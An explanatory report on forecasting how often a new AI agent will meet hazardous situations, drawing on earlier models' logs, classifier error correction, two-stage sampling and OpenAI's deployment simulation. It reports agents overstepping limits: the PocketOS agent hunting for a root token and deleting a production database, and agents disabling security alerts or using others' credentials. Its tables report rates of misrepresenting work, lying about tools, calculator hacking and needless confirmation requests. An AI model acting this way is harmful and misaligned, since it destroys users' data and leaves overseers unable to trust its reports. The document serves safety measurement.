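# Using an earlier model's traffic to estimate how often a new AI agent will meet hazardous situations

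## What is being estimated, and why use an earlier model's traffic?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other programs or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses roughly this definition. Developers put a new model into their agents every few months. Before each release, they want to know how often the new model will meet situations where a wrong action does serious damage. No record of this exists for a model that nobody has used yet, but developers often have logs of an earlier model doing similar work for similar customers, so the estimate can start from those logs.

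An incident from April 2026 illustrates the situations in question. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms. It was working in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent searched through unrelated files, found a token with root-level rights, and deleted the live database and its backups with one command. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relies on the account that the founder, Jer Crane, published in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code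 auto mode* describes a similar case, in which an agent inside the company hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

A *hazardous situation* is a state in which a plausible action by the agent could cause serious harm, whether or not the agent takes it. Crane's agent was in one once it held the root token and its task was still blocked. If it had stopped there and asked him what to do, the situation would have been just as hazardous, but nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

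The count requires definitions of "serious" and "plausible". A severity scale is enough to define "serious". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses one from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. "Plausible" is harder to define. An agent with a command line could in principle erase the disk at any moment, so counting every session where serious harm is possible would include nearly all of them. "Plausible" has to mean something like "an action this agent might really take in pursuit of this task", and an action that is far-fetched for one model may be plausible for the next.

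The *predecessor* is the earlier, deployed model whose logs the developer uses, and the *successor* is the new agent, which has not yet been deployed. A *tool call* is a single use of a tool, such as running one command or editing one file. A *session* is all the work on a user's request, which can include hundreds of tool calls. The *environment* is the tools, permissions, data and live systems available to the agent during a session.

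### The situation and the response to it

*Situation frequency* is the number of hazardous situations of one kind per session, task or tool call. The *misbehaviour rate* is the share of responses or sessions in which the model does something undesired. If that share is taken over the hazardous sessions only, multiplying it by the situation frequency gives the expected frequency of misbehaviour in those situations. For example, suppose 200 sessions in a million leave an agent with live database credentials and a blocked task, and the agent does damage in 5% of those. The developer should then expect ten damaging sessions per million.

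Either factor can change without the other. If the developer adds a connector that gives many more customers' agents access to production databases, there will be more hazardous sessions, but the same model will still err in 5% of them. If the developer instead retrains the model to ask before it deletes anything, customers will still hand over live credentials, so there will still be 200 hazardous sessions, but the model will err in fewer than 5% of them.

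OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines on self-harm and suicide became 65% rarer after a model update and further safeguards. The first figure describes the people who write to ChatGPT, and the second describes how ChatGPT answers them, which can improve a great deal without any change in who writes.

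Reported misbehaviour rates often combine how often a situation arises with how often the model misbehaves in it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's rates per 100,000 assistant turns, over all the traffic sampled. Hateful output rose from 17.8 under GPT-5.2 to 39.0 under GPT-5.4. You can't tell from those two numbers alone whether users asked for more of it or the model refused less. To find out, you have to hold one factor constant. Deployment simulation does this by having a new model continue logged conversations from a chosen point, so the situations stay the same and only the model changes.

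### The expected count

What the developer wants for the successor is a number of hazardous situations over some period, say the first month after release. It helps to sort sessions into kinds, where a kind is a combination of user, task and environment (an experienced engineer, fixing a bug, with access to production). Then

expected count = N × Σₖ (pₖ × hₖ)

where N is the number of sessions, pₖ is the share of sessions that are of kind k, and hₖ is the chance that the hazard arises within a session of that kind. The sum is the situation frequency per session. (If the hazard can recur within one session, read hₖ as the average number of times it does.)

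Users, tasks and environments all belong in the formula because each affects how easily a wrong command goes through. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By their 750th session, this rose to more than 40%. Among customers using Claude through its API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. As for environments, the token at PocketOS would have done little harm if it had given access only to the staging copy.

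The predecessor's logs supply all three terms, at least for the traffic the developer is allowed to examine. For the successor, N is a sales forecast and the shares pₖ are an assumption, usually that the same users will bring the same tasks to the same environments, although a more capable agent gives users reasons to change what they do with it. Williams and colleagues warn that recent traffic may not match that of a more capable model, and list new applications, new third-party connectors and seasonal habits among the causes. OpenAI, in a post on how it measures alignment, likewise notes that changing users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. If the predecessor never worked in some environment, its logs contain no hₖ for that environment to carry over.

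Even where the logs do contain an hₖ, it depends partly on how the predecessor behaved. The PocketOS agent got the root token only because it went looking. This was an *agent-created situation*, one that arises only because of the agent's own earlier actions, and an agent that had stopped at the mismatch would never have been in it. Stopping there is ordinary behaviour. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, 12% of the time it is to request missing credentials, tokens or access. If the model had searched instead, some of those occasions would have turned into the PocketOS situation, though not all, since not every machine has a live token on it. So an hₖ measured on a predecessor that asks will be too low for a successor that searches, even if the users, tasks and environments stay the same.

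In an invented example, the predecessor met 200 hazardous situations in 1,000,000 sessions, a frequency of 0.02%. The successor will serve 3,000,000 sessions at twice that frequency, 0.04%, which gives 1,200 situations. The threefold volume comes from the sales forecast. To see where the doubling could come from, suppose all 200 situations arose in the 1% of sessions that had access to a live database, so that h was 2% in those sessions and zero elsewhere.

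- If users give the successor live access in 2% of sessions and h stays at 2%, the count is 3,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 1,200.
- If live access stays at 1% of sessions and a more dogged agent pushes h up to 4%, the count is 3,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.04, which is again 1,200.

Tighter default permissions would directly remedy the first, while the second depends on how the agent works, which training might change. If both happen at once, the count is 2,400. Chance variation in the original 200 is small by comparison (a standard deviation of about 14, if the situations arise independently). Nearly all the uncertainty comes from those factors of two, and more traffic from the earlier model wouldn't reduce it.

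With a misbehaviour rate of 5%, the predecessor did damage ten times. A successor with a fifth of that rate, 1%, would still do damage twelve times, because it meets six times as many hazardous situations.

### Per message, tool call, session or user

The choice of denominator can change a frequency several-fold while everything it describes stays the same. In OpenAI's estimates from 2025, possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of a week's users. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT the figures were 0.03% and 0.15%. People send many messages, and one is enough to put a user in the count. (The suicide figures don't convert so neatly: the 0.05% of messages that OpenAI reports includes implicit indicators, whereas the 0.15% of users covers explicit ones only.)

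Tool calls are a convenient unit for measuring agents because developers can see them even where they can't see whole sessions. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but can't reliably link the separate requests that customers' agents send through the API. It therefore sampled 998,481 individual API tool calls, and its classifier judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible (an email to a customer, for example). If irreversible actions were spread randomly across calls, a session of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They presumably aren't, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails, while one that edits files under version control may never do anything it can't undo. Without the links between calls, the 0.8% can't be converted into a share of sessions. Sampling by tool call also over-represents long workflows, such as software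 jobs with many repeated edits.

The choice of unit also changes the forecast. Suppose the predecessor's million sessions averaged 20 tool calls each, so that 200 hazardous situations come to one per 100,000 calls. If the successor averages 40 calls on the same jobs, the per-call frequency predicts 400 situations per million sessions, while the per-session frequency predicts 200. Which frequency to use depends on whether the hazard comes with the job (the customer's database is live or it isn't) or with each further step the agent takes. The session seems the better unit for most agent hazards, since a blocked task and a stray token may appear at different steps, with no single call showing both. But a forecaster who uses it should check whether sessions are getting longer.

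Rates per session and per user also differ. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. If 80 of those sessions had been hazardous, the rate would be 0.02% of sessions. It would be 0.034% of people if each session came from a different person, and far lower if a few heavy users accounted for most of them.

Rates with filtered denominators are the easiest to misread. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in auto mode, where an automated classifier decides which actions to block. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, it found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode ones. If the pipeline flagged one manual session in a thousand (a made-up figure), the rate across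 all manual sessions would be about 6 per 100,000, plus whatever the pipeline missed. These percentages also measure misbehaviour, not exposure to hazards, so a flagged session in which the agent met a hazard and behaved well isn't counted in the 6.3%.

### Uses, and alternatives to logs

Developers who train an agent on hazardous scenarios have to decide how many of each kind to include, and test designers face much the same choice. Developers can use the expected frequencies to set sampling weights (importance weights, which correct for the difference between the training mix and real use). The estimates also help them plan safeguards, since a small team can review 1,200 alerts a month by hand but not 1,200,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, reports that simulated deployments have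 already informed the company's mitigations and release decisions.

A developer without logs can ask experts to guess, write synthetic scenarios, or collect real prompts that made earlier models fail. Experts may well name the right hazards, but they have little basis for estimating how often each one occurs. In synthetic scenarios, a blocked database task appears as often as the writer chose to include one. OpenAI keeps a collection of prompts that made earlier models fail, called Challenging Prompts. These prompts come from real traffic, but the way OpenAI selects them makes them a poor guide to frequency. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the challenging prompts on hate, while hateful output made up 0.039% of its production turns. On extremism, the rate on challenging prompts was 0.0% for each of four successive models, while the production rate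 varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 turns. The researchers still needed logs, because they could turn these scores into a forecast only by fitting them to production data from earlier models.

Logs can't be used to measure hazards that are too rare or too new to appear in them. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers have to search for such failures deliberately. OpenAI describes "auditor agents" that repeatedly alter a task and its environment to find ways to make a model misbehave. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but its hit rate can't be used to estimate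 how often the failure will occur in real sessions, because the auditor chooses the situations.

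## How are hazardous situations counted in agent logs?

Nobody can read a million sessions, so a language model has to do most of the reading. Developers usually draw a sample of the traffic, have a model classify each item, group similar items, check some of the labels against human judgement, and report the resulting rates. Williams and colleagues write that covering real traffic in deployment simulation depends largely on having enough data and a method sensitive enough to find the behaviour of interest. Counting hazards in logs has the same two requirements, and both are hard to meet for a hazard that arises in 0.02% of sessions, like the one in the invented example above.

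Even a sample with no cases puts an upper limit on the frequency, at about three divided by the sample size (the upper end of the 95% interval). In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI estimates production rates for 19 categories of undesirable behaviour from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. If a sample of that size contains no case of some behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000. A hazard with a frequency of 0.02% would turn up about 40 times in 200,000 sessions, which is enough for a rough estimate if the classifier recognises those cases.

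The developer also has to instruct the classifier to judge the agent's situation, not its response. The classifier has to assess what a plausible next action could have done, given the state the agent was in (which credentials it held, whether the database was live, whether the task was blocked).

### Clio: grouping conversations by topic

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

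1. Clio extracts *facets* from each conversation, meaning attributes such as its topic, its language or the number of turns. Ordinary code can count the turns, while a language model has to supply the topic.
2. It converts one of the text facets, such as the topic, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a set number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
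3. A model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, leaving out private information.
4. Clio arranges the thousands of clusters in a hierarchy under a few dozen broad headings, using k-means again together with prompts to a model. An analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

Analysts then explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by another facet, such as the share of refusals or safety classifier scores. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so processing millions is affordable.

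To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages with a known mix of topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure what people talk about, but much weaker evidence that it can measure hazards. Its 6% error rate is 300 times the frequency of a hazard that arises in 0.02% of sessions, and the researchers had not planted any hazards in the synthetic chats.

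A session's topic is also a poor guide to whether it was dangerous. The PocketOS session would have been grouped with thousands of uneventful sessions about staging environments and credentials. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. A cluster summary about Slack settings would not show that this had happened. A developer could define a facet to detect hazards, such as "did the agent have write access to a live system?", but would have to measure its accuracy separately, since the 94% figure applies only to topics.

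Clustering can find kinds of trouble that nobody had thought to list. Tamkin and colleagues used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. They also used it to find topics on which Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged too much or too little. Someone counting hazards could likewise use clusters to list the kinds of hazard and to find where the hazard classifier goes wrong, and use other methods for the counting itself.

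Clio's published results left out business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through the API, so they contain little about agents that companies build for themselves. Anthropic's 2026 study of agents, described below, extended the approach to API traffic and to individual tool calls. In January 2026, OpenAI described a variant that looks for failures before clustering. Reasoning models, which OpenAI calls AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations (where users' settings allow it) for places where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT did something misaligned to cause it. OpenAI then clusters the findings, so the clusters consist of suspected failures instead of topics.

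Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. This difference helps in finding examples to study, but it is too small to help much in counting breaches. Changes in mood also miss any harm that the user doesn't notice.

### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

For its study of agents, Anthropic had Claude score each of 998,481 sampled API tool calls for risk and for autonomy, both on a scale of 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means the action would have little consequence if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score reflects whether the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions (low) or operating independently (high). Claude saw each call with the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. Anthropic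 then grouped similar calls into clusters, averaged the scores within each cluster, and excluded clusters with too few calls or customers from the results.

| Cluster of tool calls | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as development work | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
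| Deploying bug fixes to production web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls were low-risk. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. In the same sample, 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

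Anthropic calls its headline numbers reassuring but adds that averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. This is a serious limitation for counting hazards, because a mean doesn't determine how many calls score above a given threshold. For example, a mean risk of 3.6 for deploying bug fixes could come from a cluster where every call scores 3 or 4, or from one where 90% of calls score 3 and 10% score 9.

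Even a full list of scores would leave the threshold vague. Anthropic deliberately set no rigid criteria for each level, so that Claude could consider things nobody had anticipated. It treats the scores as comparative, so a 7 is riskier than a 4, but neither has a fixed definition. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) instead uses defined levels to rate autonomy. Its judge picks one of five, from "Did Not Complete" to "Autonomous Completion", and is told not to mark an agent down for asking about essential information that it couldn't have known. A developer can count sessions at a defined level and compare the count with next year's, but a hazard the rubric's author didn't foresee may not fit any level.

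The more basic difficulty is that Anthropic's risk score applies to the action, not the situation. If an agent has a root token and its task is blocked, a call that deletes the database should score high. A call that reads a log file while the agent works out what to do scores low, and if the agent stops to ask the user, there may be no tool call to score. A count of high-risk calls therefore leaves out hazardous situations that the predecessor handled well but a less careful successor might handle badly.

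Counting is even harder when API calls aren't linked to each other. Claude can read the earlier steps that a customer's software included in a request, but it may not be able to tell whether two risky calls in the sample came from the same session. If they did, counting them separately would overstate the number of dangerous sessions.

Over-representing long workflows also distorts the shares. Suppose, for illustration, that coding sessions average 100 tool calls and all other sessions average five. If coding accounts for half of the calls, it accounts for only about 5% of the sessions. The nearly 50% for software engineering could therefore correspond to a much smaller share of the jobs that people give to agents. An analyst who knew the length of each session could correct for this by weighting each call by one divided by that length, but this again requires linking the calls within each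 session.

Claude's labels tend to overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. Many transcripts contain text from people who aren't directing the agent, for example when an agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. A footnote gives 80% as the upper bound for direct human oversight, but the main text uses that figure for safeguards of any kind, so the 73% looks like the better upper bound. The estimates can also miss human oversight, because a customer's staff may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

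Security tests inflate the count of the highest-risk actions. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts are tests of whether an agent can be made to steal data, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades really took place. A theft from a dummy server isn't counted as a hazardous situation here, because nothing the agent does there could cause serious harm. But dropping the whole cluster would be a mistake, because real attackers also present their work as testing, and the real thefts could be the most important cases in the sample. If four in five of the apparent thefts were tests, the true frequency of thefts would be a fifth of the measured one.

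Some of these problems don't arise in Claude Code, but people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering. A developer in Anthropic's position would probably do best to count hazards per session in Claude Code and use the API sample to identify which other kinds of work need separate counts.

Safeguards in the product also affect the logs. OpenAI points out that blocking safeguards limit what a developer can learn about how a model would have acted without them. If a filter stops a deletion, the session ends before any damage occurs, and a classifier that looks for damage will miss it. The block is still evidence that the agent was in a hazardous situation, so the data for the count should include block events.

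### Correcting for classifier errors

Suppose that a classifier flags 1.2% of sessions as hazardous. How many really are depends on its *sensitivity*, the share of hazardous sessions that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless sessions that it leaves unflagged. The flags consist of correct detections and false alarms, so if t is the true share of hazardous sessions,

observed share = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

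Solving for t gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1.2% of sessions. The true share of hazardous sessions is then (0.012 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01), or about 0.25%. In a million sessions, about 2,000 of the 12,000 flags would be correct and 10,000 would be false, and the classifier would miss about 500 hazardous sessions. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

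For rare hazards the answer depends heavily on error rates that the developer knows only approximately. Here is the true share implied by the same 1.2% of flagged sessions under other assumptions:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.88% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.989 | 0.13% |
| 0.8 | 0.988 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.51% |
| 0.138 | 0.99 | 1.56% |

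At a specificity of 0.988, false alarms account for every flag. At any lower specificity the formula returns a negative share, so one of the inputs must be wrong. Distinguishing 0.988 from 0.99 takes a lot of labelled data, however. If reviewers check 1,000 harmless sessions and find that the classifier flagged ten of them, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the implied true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.9%. With 10,000 harmless sessions and the same proportion flagged, the true share could still be anywhere from zero to roughly 0.5%.

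The two lowest sensitivities in the table come from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), which tested classifiers under strict limits on false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% (a specificity of 0.99), a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of the cases it was meant to catch, but only 13.8% when the model reasoned before answering. Reasoning pushed its confidence towards the extremes, so it was nearly certain even when it was wrong, and no threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct answers. Current models may well do better, but these results are a reason to distrust an assumed sensitivity of 0.8. They are also a reason not to choose a classifier by its overall accuracy, since a hazard counter has to work at very low false-alarm rates.

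False alarms also make changes over time look smaller. If the true share doubled from 0.25% to 0.5%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%, an increase of about a sixth.

The same algebra applies to Anthropic's figure for human involvement. Suppose Claude recognises every call that has a human in the loop but also reports a human in 20% of the calls that have none, an invented rate used for illustration. The observed 73% would then correspond to a true share of (0.73 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 66%. The share of calls with no human involved would be 34% instead of 27%, an increase of about a quarter.

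All of this assumes that someone knows which sessions are hazardous. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* uses a similar label, sorting interactions by how much is at stake. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and human validation agreed with them 86.7% of the time. The human annotators agreed with one another only 77.6% of the time. Ordinary sessions are presumably easier to label than the ones in such a test, but a specificity of 0.99 has no clear meaning for cases on which two careful people disagree. The best remedy is probably a narrower definition, because reviewers will agree much more often on whether the agent held a credential that could delete live data than on whether a session was "high-stakes".

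The classifier's error rates have to come from traffic similar to the traffic under study. A classifier that rarely raises false alarms on coding sessions may raise many on security tests, and a validation set of synthetic chats would not show this. Its sensitivity may also change, because a new tool or a new group of customers can make hazards more or less obvious.

### Sampling rare events in two stages

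Developers can have reviewers measure the classifier's error rates on the traffic itself instead of assuming them. In *two-stage sampling*, a lightweight classifier screens every session, and reviewers then carefully examine a random sample of the sessions it flagged and another of those it didn't. For example, if the classifier flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, reviewers might read 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 990,000.

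- Among the flagged sessions they find 50 hazards, a rate of 5%. Applied to all 10,000, that makes 500.
- Among the unflagged sessions they find one hazard, a rate of 0.1%. Applied to all 990,000, that makes 990.

The estimate is 1,490 hazardous sessions, and two-thirds of it comes from a single session in the unflagged sample. The estimate would have been 500 without that session and 2,480 with one more like it. Either could easily have happened by chance. If the true rate among unflagged sessions is one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain no hazardous sessions 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. A 95% interval for the total runs from about 500 to about 6,000. The estimate should be published with that interval and the counts from both groups.

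The count should include unflagged sessions, even though reviewing one rarely turns up a hazard. Without them, the count would be 500 with a standard error of about 70, and it would omit two-thirds of the estimated hazards. The small standard error would make the count look reliable, and reviewers couldn't detect the omission because the hazards that the screen missed are all in unflagged sessions.

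Splitting the reviews evenly is a bad choice in this example. It gives the total a standard error of about 990, compared with about 860 if the developer had skipped the screen and reviewed 2,000 sessions at random. The best division puts about 130 reviews on flagged sessions and 1,870 on unflagged ones, which lowers the standard error to about 750. Most of the reviews should go to the unflagged group because nearly all the uncertainty lies there, even though its hit rate is fifty times lower. A screen with a lower threshold would improve the estimate further. The one in the example flags only a third of the estimated hazards, and flagging more of them would leave fewer to infer from the small number that reviewers find in unflagged sessions.

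A language model can do part of the review. If it reads 20,000 unflagged sessions and about one in 1,000 is hazardous, it should encounter about 20 hazards, and the standard error from that group falls from 990 to about 220. False alarms become a problem again, because a model that is wrong about one harmless session in 1,000 will also report about 20 false hazards. People can identify these by reading the roughly 40 reported sessions. Hazards the model missed are harder to find because they are among the nearly 20,000 sessions it did not report.

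Such estimates weight each hazard by the inverse of its session's chance of being selected for review. Each flagged session had a one-in-ten chance, so each hazard found there counts as ten. Each unflagged session had a one-in-990 chance, so the one hazard found there counts as 990. The total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,490, as before. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which applies these methods to content moderation, traces this kind of estimator to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work. The weighting works for any selection probabilities, as long as the analyst knows them and none is zero.

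The screen can give each session a score instead of just flagging some sessions, and the chance of review can rise smoothly with the score. Meta's open-source software ml_sampler combines model scores with random sampling in this way. Even very inaccurate scores don't bias the estimate, because each reviewed session is weighted by the inverse of its chance of review. However, a hazardous session with a very low score gets a very large weight if it is sampled. Setting a minimum chance of review for every session limits these weights.

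A similar technique works much better for estimating misbehaviour rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the probability of harmful outputs that a model rarely produces in response to a given query. The method samples from unsafe versions of the model, which produce such outputs more often, and corrects for the difference. With 500 samples it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. But it keeps the query fixed, and developers have no equivalent way to make customers produce hazardous situations more often, so they still have to estimate the frequency of those situations from logs.

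### LASER

Careful review is expensive even when language models do it. OpenAI says its recent method, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data, so that the company can evaluate the safety of its models more efficiently. A logistic classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Once the embeddings exist, the classifier can score millions of conversations with almost no compute.

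A reasoning model could label a small batch of conversations, and a logistic classifier could learn from those labels and score the rest of the traffic. The highest-scoring conversations would then go to the reasoning model for the next round of labels. This should work with few labels. Buckmann and Hill's *Improving text classification* tested logistic regression on embeddings from a small language model in 17 sentence-classification tasks. With tens of labelled examples, this method often matched or beat a large model. However, those tasks used single sentences and two to four categories. A hazard in an agent session can depend on two steps that are hundreds of tool calls apart, and one embedding of the whole session may not preserve the connection between them.

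If such a loop found 900 hazardous sessions in a million, the developer would know that there were at least 900, but not whether the total was 1,000 or 10,000, because the loop searches mainly where hazards are common. That focus is useful for safety evaluation, since a test set should be full of difficult cases. To estimate frequency with the same loop, the developer would have to record each session's chance of selection and keep sending some randomly chosen low-scoring sessions to the reasoning model. Otherwise, each round trains the classifier on the kinds of hazard that earlier rounds found, and a kind that scored low at the start may never get a label.

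## How well has one model's traffic predicted the next model's failures?

Williams and colleagues tested whether traffic from earlier ChatGPT models could predict a new model's failures. They forecast how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each in the "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers). They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

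These forecasts estimate how often a model misbehaves, not how often it meets hazardous situations. They are still relevant to the second question because the researchers could also keep the model fixed and change only the conversations, which shows how much that change affects the misbehaviour rates.

### The replay procedure

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from the predecessor's recent conversations. For each one it keeps the prefix up to and including that message and discards the rest, including the predecessor's reply.
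2. The successor writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as OpenAI can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each category) labels each new reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the successor's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

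Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair, but a grader that misses half of all hateful replies will miss half of them in both samples. The forecast can then match the outcome even though both are half the true rate.

The replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to it or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That result may not hold for agents, because an agent's next step depends on how its last step changed a live system.

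Eleven of the categories are disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. OpenAI refined these nine from the categories in a December 2025 post on its alignment blog, where it had already proposed using production conversations to evaluate models. The traffic comes only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It includes no business, API or coding-agent traffic.

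### Scoring the forecasts

The researchers compared their forecasts with two baselines. One uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of prompts that made earlier models fail. For each category of disallowed content, they fitted a straight line between the logarithm of a model's score on those prompts and the logarithm of its production rate, then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. Each line rests on only three earlier models, so its forecast can be far off. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing. The resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

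The other baseline, the *previous-rate baseline*, assumes that the successor will misbehave as often as its predecessor did. It requires only the predecessor's counts and no simulation.

Most of the published comparisons use the *symmetric multiplicative error*, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 has an error of 2× whether the outcome is 5 or 20. The statistical tests use a different score, the *negative log-likelihood*. If the forecast rate is p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

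−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. It measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. The researchers add half a case to each count before turning it into a forecast, since a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite penalty as soon as one case appeared.

The two scores can disagree, because the log-likelihood gives much more weight to common misbehaviour. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and 3.5 for extremism. But the error on fabricated facts lowered the log-likelihood about 40 times as much, because their actual rate was 322 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 for extremism. The multiplicative errors are therefore more useful for judging forecasts of rare hazards.

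### The direction of change

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts if a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5× in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories, including those for which Challenging Prompts has no score, deployment simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

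Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model scored 0.0%, so the test predicted no direction of change. In the ten cases where it did predict one, it was right seven times and simulation was right nine times. When small changes are also included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Simulation still looks better, but its lead is smaller than in the headline figures.

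The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but left out the previous-rate baseline, which was the harder one to beat.

### The size of the rates

OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5× across the GPT-5 series, and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of category and release.

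A correlation that high is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it may seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For example, GPT-5.2 misrepresented its work in 256 of 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 259. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation between predicted and actual rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the prediction. The median error is about 1.5× for both methods.

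A selection of those rates, per 100,000 replies, shows where each method did well:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
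| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

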